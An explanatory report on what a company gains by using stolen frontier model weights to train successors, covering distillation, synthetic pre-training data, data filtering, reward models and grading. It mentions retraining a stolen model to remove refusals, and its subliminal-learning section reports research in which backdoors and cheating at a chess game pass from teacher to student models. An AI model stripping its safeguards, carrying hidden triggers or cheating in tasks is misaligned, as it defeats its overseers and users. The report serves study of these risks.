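# Using a stolen frontier model to help build its successors

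## What does it mean to build new models with a stolen one?

A large language model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they hold nearly everything the model can do. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, define them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. This makes the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) an obvious target for theft.

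A thief could use a stolen model directly, for hacking, surveillance or ordinary office work. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, and a thief with an AI lab could do the same.

### Two gains from one theft

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, are both some way behind the frontier and obtain the same stolen weights on the same day.

Alder deploys the model to do whatever it is good at for Alder's customers or government, such as writing software or finding security holes in other people's networks. If the model refuses some of these jobs, Alder can retrain it a little until the refusals stop. Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists removing refusals as one of seven motives for theft. Alder probably won't get rich by selling public access, though. Banerjee expects the original developer to undercut a thief, since the developer has more chips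 and economies of scale. Even if the stolen model wasn't yet on sale, the developer could respond by selling it.

Alder gets the full benefit of the stolen model as soon as it's running, because the model doesn't improve after that. Meanwhile, the original developer trains a better one and free models catch up. Eventually, Alder has an old model and is no better at making new ones than it was before.

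Birch uses the stolen model only internally. Its engineers have it write practice problems with worked solutions, grade the attempts of Birch's own half-trained model, fix the training code, and review experiment results. Nobody outside Birch sees any benefit for months. Then Birch finishes that model, the successor, sooner than it would have without the stolen one, or has a better successor on the same date. This head start is the second gain. It can last after the stolen file stops being useful, because Birch can use its stronger model to help build another.

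A company can use a stolen model both to serve customers and to help train new models. The only constraint is that chips being used to answer customers' questions can't be used to grade training exercises at the same time.

### How a lab makes a model, and where a stolen one could help

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Washington think tank CNAS about Chinese firms that train on American models' answers, divides model development into pre-training and post-training.

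In pre-training, the developer feeds a new model an enormous quantity of text, including much of the public internet, and the model learns to predict what comes next. To predict well, it has to learn facts, grammar and a good deal of reasoning. The supply of good text is limited, but a stolen model could write more of it (synthetic data). It could also label each document Birch already has by subject and quality, and remove duplicates, errors and junk.

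Post-training makes this broad but unruly model useful, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate examples of very good answers. Human experts can write these examples, but they are slow and expensive. A stolen model can produce them in bulk, along with its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before an answer. This reasoning is valuable training data, and CNAS notes that many US developers hide it so that competitors can't train on it. Birch can read all of it because it runs the stolen model on its own machines. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and here the stolen model is the teacher and Birch's model is the student.

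The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at each of a set of hard problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. A few lines of ordinary code can score the answer to a sum. CNAS contrasts this with a request to convert an entire codebase to another programming language with every connected feature still working. Judging whether such a conversion has succeeded requires a very capable grader, and Birch's own models may not be good enough.

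These stages depend on one another. If a model fails every attempt at a problem during reinforcement learning, all of its attempts score the same and it learns nothing from that problem. Fine-tuning the model on good solutions beforehand helps it succeed at least some of the time on more problems, so it can learn from more of them. What it learns can then go into the pre-training data for the next model. CNAS calls this loop a flywheel. Help from a stolen model at an early stage can therefore make the later stages more productive.

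The stages leave out experiments, which take up much of the working day in an AI lab. Before a lab commits its chips to a big training run, its researchers test ideas, such as a new mix of data or a different way to score attempts, on smaller models. Many of the ideas fail. Someone has to write the code for each test, launch it, diagnose any crashes, read the results and decide what to try next. A stolen model could take on part of this work. Developers already use their own models this way, and the Chinese company MiniMax has claimed, according to CNAS, that its M2.7 was the first model to assist in its own training. But each experiment would still need chips and hours to run.

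### The fallback model

The theft is worth to Birch only what the stolen model adds beyond the fallback model, which is the best model Birch could have got by other means. The fallback might be one of Birch's own models, an open model (one whose developer lets anybody download the weights), or a competitor's model that Birch pays to access. Comparing the stolen model with no AI at all would greatly overstate the theft's value, because Birch would have used AI even if the theft had failed.

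Suppose, for illustration, that the research for Birch's successor would take 48 months without AI, and that the stolen model would make Birch's whole research programme, including the time spent waiting for experiments, go 5 times as fast (a research speed multiplier of 5). The research would then take 9.6 months, and the theft seems to have saved Birch more than three years.

But say that an open model would have given Birch a multiplier of 4. With that model the research takes 12 months. The theft has saved 2.4 months, or about ten weeks. What counts is the ratio of the two multipliers:

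speed-up from the theft = multiplier with the stolen model ÷ multiplier with the fallback model

Here that is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25. Had the open model given a multiplier of only 2, the ratio would be 2.5, and the saving would be 14.4 months. So the same stolen file can be worth ten weeks or more than a year, depending on what else Birch could have used. (The final training run comes on top in every case.)

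The open models Birch could fall back on also improve while it works. If they trail the frontier by three months, then about three months after the theft Birch could download something roughly as good as what it stole. Banerjee makes this point about what other governments would pay a thief, and doubts that frontier weights are worth much extra if open models are only a couple of months behind.

How much a stolen model helps depends on the company and the task. For writing code, a company with paid access to the best models on the market already has a strong alternative, while a company that the developers refuse to serve has to use open models. For grading arithmetic, almost any model is good enough, so the stolen one adds nothing.

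Paid access, the fallback, is worse than stolen weights in some ways and better in another. The customer doesn't see the hidden reasoning, usually can't retrain the model freely, and can lose the account at any time. But the model runs on somebody else's chips, whereas a thief has to find chips to run what it stole. CNAS lists this as one advantage of distilling through a US provider, because it leaves the distiller's own scarce computing power free for other things.

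### What the weights leave out

Birch has a finished model but lacks most of the recipe for making one. Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) "but not much else". The file doesn't include the training data, the practice problems and their graders, or a record of the many ideas the developer tried and dropped.

Banerjee allows for an exception when a developer trains a model on its own internal documents or lets it keep learning while it works inside the company. Trade secrets could then end up in the weights, and a thief might extract them just by asking the model questions. Banerjee adds that this may not matter much in practice, since anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets as well. A commenter on the post doubted that today's models have ever seen the insights that went into making them, but thought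 the weights might reveal something about the training data.

Banerjee argues that a company that wants to build its own models could still benefit from stealing one that another lab uses internally and has not released. In the post's example, an imaginary GPT-8 makes OpenAI's research five times as fast. A thief could run GPT-8 in its own lab and get the same speedup, which would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog the leaders. Banerjee thinks a model that doesn't speed up research may be less valuable to steal.

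These two claims are compatible. A stolen model could do useful engineering work without revealing how its developer built it, just as a brilliant engineer hired from a competitor would still be useful after forgetting every detail of how the competitor works. Whether the model has been released matters because it affects what a company could use without stealing it. Once a model is on sale, a company like Birch may be able to pay to use it. No other company can fall back on a model that exists only inside OpenAI, so the gap between the stolen model and the alternative is likely to be widest in that case.

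The argument is only a sketch, from a post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, and the fivefold speed-up is illustrative rather than measured. It looks like an upper bound on what a thief would gain. The figure is relative to having no AI, so it overstates the gain for any thief who could use another decent model. It also assumes that the weights alone provide the whole speed-up, when some of OpenAI's would surely come from its chips, its software tools and staff who know how the model behaves. A thief with fewer chips would run fewer copies and wait longer for each experiment.

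### What evidence there is

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier lab's weights or using them to train a successor. There also doesn't seem to be an official statement that this has never happened.

The closest case in 2026 was a pair of breaches in October at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts. So outsiders do sometimes reach unfinished models, but these belonged to a hosting company's customers, not to a frontier lab. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators blamed a criminal group that was after money. Neither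 account mentions anyone using the models to train other models.

Two incidents at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, came close in other ways. In April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, and said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor. The group could use the model, but nothing in the report suggests that it had a copy. In October, the security startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems during a test and saw, among other things, staff chats about advanced models. Anthropic said that Cathedral had touched no weights, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post. Cathedral's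 access was almost the reverse of Birch's, because it saw how people inside a lab talk about their models but did not get the models themselves.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it might appear, because work inside a closed lab may well be the hardest use of stolen weights to spot from outside. A thief who offers a stolen model to the public, as Alder might, runs a real risk of exposure. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a secret passphrase into its model and then try the phrase on any suspicious product. Birch never gives outsiders access to the stolen model, so the developer can't test it this way. A government that had stolen weights would also have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet.

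Evidence about the size of the gain therefore has to come from elsewhere. Labs that build with their own models do the most similar work, because they hold the weights and use them for the same jobs that Birch would. But they also have the recipe, so their figures may well overstate what a thief could achieve.

Companies that train on competitors' outputs are in a position much closer to Birch's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale. Such firms get a model's answers without its weights, and nobody outside knows how much the answers improved their models. CNAS explains that measuring this directly would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds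 of millions of dollars and require data that outside analysts can't get. This experiment would also be close to the comparison with the fallback model that one would want for stolen weights.

Scenarios do deal with theft itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines that China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing the weights of a leading US model. The figure is a forecasters' judgement about an invented company. Simple models, like the calculation with 5 and 4 above, are easier to check, but someone still has to supply the multipliers.

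## How can a stolen model make training data for a stronger model?

Suppose Birch wants its half-trained model, the student, to become good at competition mathematics. Birch's engineers collect many thousands of problems from textbooks, forums and old contests, or ask a model to invent some. The stolen model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning and an answer to each problem, often several times. The engineers then throw out examples that look useless, remove duplicates, and fine-tune the student on the rest.

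AI companies already use their own earlier models to make training data for stronger ones, and Birch would do much the same with a stolen one. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook about post-training, describes labs that train a large model mostly for internal use, as a source of such data. According to Lambert, this became practical with GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 weren't reliable enough to write or check training data. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, from 2022, was the first well-documented large-scale case. A model criticised its own answers against a list of written principles and revised them, and Anthropic then trained on the revised answers.

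### Worked solutions for fine-tuning

Each step involves choices, and the best choice often isn't obvious. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find good choices. They changed one step at a time and built a dataset of 31,600 examples for each variant. They then fine-tuned the same small open model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion weights) on each dataset and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, coding and science.

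The student's average score was 17.2 points higher with the best source of coding questions than with the worst. Drawing on the two best sources gave a better student (41.3) than spreading the same number of questions over 16 sources (36.4). Model-written questions did about as well as human-written ones. Having the teacher solve each question 16 times, so that the student saw several routes to an answer, also worked well as an alternative to using more questions, so a company short of good problems can get more training data from the ones it has.

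Filtering out bad answers made no real difference in one test on maths problems. A GPT model checked the teacher's answers, and the team trained a student on those that passed. That student averaged 40.0, against 41.6 for one trained on a random selection of the same size. Perhaps a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain a lot of good reasoning, or perhaps the check removed too many of the hard problems.

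Over four versions of the project's recipe, a 7-billion-weight student's score on AIME 2025, a hard school mathematics contest, rose from 12.7% to 53.3%. The later versions used far more data and a different teacher, so the gain didn't come only from better choices. The theft gives Birch a teacher, but Birch would still have to do most of this work itself, experimenting to find out which questions to ask.

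A partial exception is that models memorise some of their training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied models whose post-training data is public, so they could compare the models' outputs with the original examples. Much of the text the models generated was very close to actual training examples. A new model trained on this text scored about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. Birch might therefore recover rough copies of some of the developer's examples, including some of the problems used in reinforcement learning. The study covered small open models, and nobody knows how much of this would apply to a frontier model.

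### Rewriting the web for pre-training

Fine-tuning may need a million examples, but pre-training needs trillions of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). The usual way to make synthetic data on that scale is to have a model rewrite text that people have already written. The model takes the facts from a web page and presents them as a tutorial, say, or as a maths problem with a solution. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by the data company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported heavy use of rewriting or real gains from it.

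Models reportedly learn several times faster when some of their training text has been rewritten. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights each, on different mixtures of text. When a third of the text was rewritten and the rest came straight from the web, models with large training budgets became as good at predicting unseen text as models trained only on web text, 5 to 10 times faster. DatologyAI trained a model with 8 billion weights on its own rewritten data, and after 23.2 billion tokens it matched a model trained on 180 billion tokens of open web text, a speed-up of 7.7 times.

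Both figures probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because they come from comparisons with web text that had little or no filtering, and a serious lab would clean its text first. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, also started from a better collection of pages than its baseline used, so some of its gain may have come from the pages rather than the rewriting. Its speed-up was 2.7 times against Nemotron-Synth, a strong set of rewritten text from Nvidia.

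*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, comparing rewritten text with well-curated web text. The team trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The curated web text scored 13.77, while a mixture of half ordinary web text and half pages rewritten as maths problems scored 15.31. Several older styles of rewriting, such as plain Wikipedia-style paraphrases, scored no better than the curated text, and some scored worse. So rewriting helps a lab that already has good data, but only with the right instructions, and the gain is smaller than in the headline figures.

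A stolen model's value as a rewriter depends mostly on how good a rewriter has to be. Niklaus and colleagues tested five sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model. The version with 1 billion weights produced better training text than the one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76). With a larger student of 6.2 billion weights, the two scored nearly the same, at 16.85 and 16.69. DatologyAI saw little improvement from rewriters above 3 billion weights, and Kang and colleagues saw no reliable improvement above about 8 billion. Anyone can download models of this size for free, so for ordinary rewriting a stolen frontier model adds almost nothing to the fallback.

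That conclusion comes from students with at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. Niklaus and colleagues also found that a model with 4 billion weights did better than one with 1 billion (14.58 against 13.72) in one style of rewriting, which requires the model to analyse the page and plan before it writes. A stronger rewriter might therefore be worthwhile when the instructions are more demanding. But when Kang and colleagues projected their results to larger students, the advantage of synthetic text tended to shrink.

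A strong model ought to matter more when it supplies the content of the training text as well as its form. So far, text written mostly from a model's memory has given discouraging results. Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-weight model write textbooks from scratch, and models trained only on these did notably worse than models trained on web text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens, built from 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Niklaus and colleagues trained on an earlier release of this dataset, which scored 10.03, well below the 13.77 for curated web text.

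But *It's All Training* also mentions that labs have begun to put reasoning written by models, such as DeepSeek's R1, into their pre-training data. The model that writes this reasoning has to solve hard problems, which a model with 1 billion weights can't do. If a stolen model is useful for pre-training, it is probably for writing this kind of data.

### Labelling and cleaning what already exists

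Most pre-training text will still be human writing, and the rival has to decide which of it to keep. The web is far too big for a frontier model to process in full. A common solution is to have a strong model score a sample of pages, train a small classifier to predict those scores, and run the classifier over the rest. The web pages in FineWeb-Edu were filtered this way, using scores from 0 to 5 for educational value given by the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

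Niklaus and colleagues show how much such labels can help. A model that they trained only on pages with scores of 4 or 5 averaged 11.82 on their benchmarks, while the same model trained on pages with scores of 0 or 1 averaged 8.83. That difference is bigger than most styles of rewriting made. They raised the average to 12.99 by combining filtering with rewriting, replacing half of the high-scoring text with rewritten versions of the low-scoring pages, which a filter would normally throw away.

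Labels also help to choose practice problems. Guha and colleagues had a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, rate the difficulty of coding questions and kept the hardest. For maths, they had a model answer every question and kept those with the longest answers. The best such filter improved results over random selection by 4% for maths and 6% for code. Stronger models usually made better filters, which slightly favours using a stolen model, although the models compared were all cheap by the standards of the time.

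A stolen model could also judge which of two answers is better. Lambert puts the cost of one such label at a dollar or more from a person, sometimes over ten dollars, and at less than a cent from a model. People disagree with one another a lot, but their mistakes tend to cancel out, whereas a model makes the same mistakes every time. Leading labs still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. Birch could get most of the saving with an open model, and would need the stolen one only for material that weaker models can't judge, such as a long proof.

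### How a student can pass its teacher

A student model trained only to imitate its teacher's average answer could at best match the teacher. To surpass it, the student has to train on data that is better than what the teacher normally produces.

One way to make training data for a stronger model is to have the teacher try each problem many times and keep only the correct solutions. Suppose the teacher solves a certain problem in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 16 of them have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.8^16) of producing at least one correct solution, and they will produce about three on average. If Birch trains only on those, its student may learn to solve this kind of problem much more than 20% of the time.

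All of this depends on recognising the right answers. Without a check, four out of five of the training examples would be wrong. For a computer program, Birch can run tests. For a textbook exercise, it can look up the answer. When there's neither, it can take a vote and treat the teacher's most common answer as correct. The vote works if the wrong attempts scatter over many different answers. If the teacher makes the same mistake in 30% of its attempts, however, the mistake will usually beat the right answer. (A check can also be wrong or open to tricks, which is a problem for graders in general.)

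The calculation also assumes that the teacher has a 20% chance of solving this particular problem on each attempt. A teacher might instead score 20% on a set of problems because it always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest. In that case, 16 attempts at each problem are no better than one.

The same arithmetic helps to show that a stolen model is most useful on problems that it can sometimes solve and the fallback model almost never can. Suppose Birch's fallback model solves the problem in only 1% of its attempts. With 16 attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 15%. To reach 97% it would need about 355 attempts, 22 times as many as the stolen model needs, so on this problem the theft saves computing power. If the fallback model never solves a problem, more attempts won't help, and the stolen model gives Birch examples that it couldn't otherwise get.

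Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, trained a student model that outperformed its teacher, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The student was the same model before its developer's post-training. Given a task description and relevant reference passages, the teacher generated practice questions and answered each several times, and the most common answer was treated as correct. It then generated harder versions of the questions the student could already answer and easier versions of the others. The team selected 500 questions that the student answered correctly only occasionally and used them for reinforcement learning.

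The student beat its teacher on six of eight tasks and roughly tied on the other two. It scored 35.7% against the teacher's 30.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and 89.8% against 88.8% on school maths problems. The comparison slightly favours the student, which was trained specifically for each task, while the teacher is a general-purpose model. But the improvement came from the reference passages, the vote, the choice of difficulty and the student's own training, without human-written questions or a better model.

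Another run of the experiment used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, as the teacher. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on medical exam questions and the small teacher 59.3%, yet GPT-4o's student scored only 2.4 points higher on them than the small teacher's student. On the other seven tasks, the difference ranged from 1.9 points higher to 0.3 points lower. This is close to the comparison between a stolen model and a fallback model, and the better teacher barely mattered. One reason may be that the teacher only had to write 500 suitable questions with mostly correct answers. The method also depends on what the student can already do. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, didn't improve at all, even with human-written questions.

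Guha and colleagues found that checking answers made no difference, but their student was much weaker than its teachers, so it could probably learn from imitating even a flawed solution. A student that has caught up with its teacher can't gain much from imitation, and needs some way to pick out attempts that are better than the teacher's average.

More thinking time can also improve the data. A model that works on a problem for an hour with software tools will find solutions that it would miss in a quick reply. A student trained on those solutions may learn to reach such solutions faster, then go further when it also has an hour. A related method gives the teacher a hint that the student won't have. Lambert describes how the coding company Cursor used this method for its Composer 2.5 model. A judge looked through the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one.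 Training then pushed the model towards what it would have written with the hint. The teacher and student were the same model, so Cursor didn't need a stronger one.

Finally, a student can have several teachers. Lambert reports that Xiaomi and DeepSeek have trained separate specialists, in maths or code for example, and combined their skills in a single student. The student may not beat the maths specialist at maths, but it can be better overall than any of its teachers. Birch could use a stolen model this way, alongside its own specialists and open models. The stolen model would then help only in subjects where it is better than all the other teachers.

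### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

The most capable model Birch can find may not be the best teacher. Guha and colleagues compared three open reasoning models as teachers. DeepSeek-R1 was stronger than QwQ-32B on several tests, by 9 points on a set of coding contests and by 23 on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet students of QwQ-32B did better, scoring on average 1.9 points higher when the teacher wrote solutions to coding questions and 2.6 points higher when the questions were in maths. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did much worse than those of either.

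A student may be too small to follow what a very capable teacher does. If the teacher skips steps that the student needs, or relies on knowledge that the student lacks, the student can learn to imitate the teacher's solutions without learning how to produce its own. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), from Apple, examines it in a simple mathematical model where the student's error first falls and then rises as the teacher gets better.

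Training data also needs variety. Niklaus and colleagues had two models of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, rewrite web pages as maths problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. But SmolLM2 made better training data, with an average score of 16.55 against 14.49 across four styles of rewriting. Qwen 3's text was much more repetitive. In a sample of 10,000, more than 7,600 of its outputs opened with the same word. A student model soon learns little more from a pattern repeated thousands of times. DatologyAI also found that a rewriter's general quality didn't predict how useful its text would be.

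So Birch can't assume that the stolen model will be a better teacher than a good open one, and would have to try both. Birch can also fine-tune the stolen model to explain more fully or vary its style, and can set the randomness of its word choices to any level. The capacity gap should be less of a problem for Birch than for a university team with a 7-billion-weight student, because Birch's successor would be close to the teacher in size, but the published experiments provide little evidence about that case.

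### Model collapse

A well-known objection to training on model output is that if each model learns only from text by the previous one, rare facts and unusual styles gradually disappear and small errors pile up. The best-known version is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in Nature in 2024.

Rare facts can disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's writing. If a fact appears in one out of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the fact. A second model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on their predecessors' output. Common facts survive, so each generation's writing becomes more uniform than the last.

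The usual reply is that developers can avoid training this way. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a 2024 paper by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argues that the damage comes from replacing real data with synthetic data, and that developers can avoid it by adding synthetic data to the real data instead. In the example above, the fact would survive because the original documents would still be in the training data. Lambert agrees, and adds that using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality also help. On this view, collapse is mostly a danger for a model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output.

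Experiments with a single round of synthetic data broadly support the reply. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten web pages, but did see some of the predicted patterns with textbooks a model had written from scratch. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, student models trained only on web pages rewritten as tutorials averaged 12.32, while models trained on an equal mix of these pages and real text averaged 14.30. The real text mainly restored everyday common sense, which the synthetic text taught poorly.

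Kang and colleagues settled on about 30% synthetic text as the best share, while Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80%. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions, and much of their rewritten text was also questions and answers. Whichever share is best, a rival with a stolen model can still mix in text from the whole public web, so model collapse is unlikely to stop it from training one successor.

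### Traits that come along with the data

Birch wants the teacher's skills but may also get some of its other traits. Many of these will be visible in the text, so Birch can find and delete examples where the stolen model refuses a request or introduces itself by its developer's name. But in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through data unrelated to them, an effect they named subliminal learning.

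Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment. The researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats and has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and punctuation. A student model then trains on the lists without seeing the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" far more often than it did before training.

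The preference passes to the student because both models started with the same weights. Training or instructing the teacher to prefer cats slightly changes its internal workings, which affects everything it writes, including which "random" numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights stores its knowledge of cats and numbers in the same places as the teacher. The easiest way for it to reproduce the teacher's numbers is to change in the same direction as the teacher did, so it also acquires the preference for cats. In a student with different starting weights, the same numbers lead to different changes. Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed between copies of one model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

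Later work found that the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared starting point, but the effect is far weaker without one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared pairs of small models that had different things in common. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of training runs produced a student that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. The typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of under one point. When they came from different model families, it happened in 14% of runs, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

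Other experiments also showed little or no transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million lists of numbers. After training on these lists, a student based on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

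Researchers also disagree about whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on details such as whether the student saw the same opening instructions in training and in testing. They saw it only with LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues produced it while training all the weights, though in a very small model. Preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, and a rival would mostly train on prose.

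A teacher model can pass on skills and hidden behaviours this way, as well as favourite animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words and had it answer unrelated everyday requests. After a student based on the same model trained on those answers, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain trigger appears. This teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on numbers, but answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and none with a man's name. A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and training on numbers it wrote raised the share of games in which its student attempted to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%.

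How much of this would affect Birch depends on how it builds the successor. If Birch pre-trains its own model and uses the stolen one only as a teacher, hidden traits should transfer weakly or not at all. If it trains the stolen weights further instead, the successor begins with all of the original's traits and shares a starting point with its teacher, so deleting suspicious examples may not remove those traits. They could include a secret passphrase like those Banerjee suggests developers train into their models, and Birch wouldn't know what to look for.

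## How well can a stolen model grade another model's training?

Once Birch's model, the student, is about as good as its teacher, it can learn little more by imitation. Most further progress has to come from reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every attempt the student makes.

In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the student makes several attempts at one problem, often eight, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Training makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The scores have to rank better attempts above worse ones, but they don't have to measure quality on an absolute scale.

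A program can score some work by checking a sum or running unit tests, which automatically check that code does what it should. But no simple program can tell whether a long report on a company's finances is sound, and a large code change can pass every test and still be too tangled for any maintainer to accept. Judging such work requires reading it, and even a small training run produces tens of thousands of attempts, far too many for people to read. So a model has to read them, and Birch has to decide whether to use the stolen one.

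### Preference labels, rubrics and direct scores

One way to grade is by comparison. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, describes how Anthropic did this in the second stage of Constitutional AI: a model read a request, some written principles and two answers marked A and B, and picked the better answer. Many thousands of such choices can train a reward model, a grader that reads a single answer and gives it a score. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a prediction of which answer the labeller preferred:

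probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that either will be preferred. If one answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that it will be preferred is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the preference labels as well as possible. The stolen model would only have to supply those labels, and a much smaller reward model could do all the grading afterwards.

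Birch may not need a frontier model, or any other labeller, for this. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut mathematical web text into chunks and split each chunk in two. They treated the real second half as the better answer to the first half, and second halves from other chunks as worse answers. Reward models trained on 11 million tokens of this data improved by up to 7.7 points on a standard test. On school maths problems, they were about as useful as reward models of similar size trained on carefully chosen comparisons. The method is unlikely to teach a grader much about large codebases.

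A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the weights are 3, 3 and 1 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, it scores 4/7, or 0.57.

How capable the grader has to be depends on how the criteria are worded. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why water expands when it freezes. Almost any model can check whether an answer explains the expansion by hydrogen bonding, but a grader has to know the science to check whether the explanation is scientifically accurate. A strong model can therefore write specific criteria in advance that a weak model can apply. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also makes grading easier by showing the grader a reference passage that the student never sees.

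Birch can also skip the rubric and ask the grader for a mark from 0 to 9. Several attempts will often get the same whole mark, but averaging the possible marks, weighted by the grader's probabilities, gives a finer score. If the grader gives a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4. Birch can read these probabilities from any model whose weights it has, stolen or open, but paid services don't always provide them. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini model as a grader, and Google's paid service didn't provide its probabilities. The services for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 did provide them.

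### Writing the tasks and tests

A grader needs practice tasks for the student model to attempt, and good ones are scarce. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that collecting the prompts is now often the hardest part of making training data, especially when each prompt needs a carefully designed environment for the student to work in. American companies can buy these environments from specialist firms. CNAS describes the equivalent Chinese industry as relatively underdeveloped, so a Chinese rival might value a model that can write environments.

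For coding, a stolen model could plant a bug in a working program and write tests that fail until the student model fixes the bug. The tests take almost no compute to run, however many attempts the student makes.

Models can also write impossible tasks. When Zhang and colleagues had a model make vague requests more specific, without guidance about what a good answer would contain, it tended to refer to documents that nobody had supplied. One rewritten task asked what a customer had demanded in a complaint email that didn't exist. Only answers that pointed out the missing email could score under the rubric. All four of the student's sampled answers scored zero, so the student had nothing to learn from.

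Their fix was to have four strong models answer the original request, pick out one or two key points from the answers, and build a realistic situation in which those points were the solution. They then kept the tasks on which the student met between 20% and 50% of the criteria. Training on these raised the student's score on a set of difficult requests from 71.0 to 76.5, whereas rubric training on the original requests lowered it to 68.6.

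Three of the four strong models were open, so Birch could do most of this without stealing a model. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much worse the tasks get when a weaker model writes them, because they found it too expensive to regenerate their data with different models.

### What a grader's mistakes do

Suppose the student attempts 1,000 problems and gets 200 right. If the grader accepts 90% of the right attempts and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 180 right attempts and 80 wrong ones. Only 69% of the accepted attempts are right, even though the grader judges 90% of all attempts correctly.

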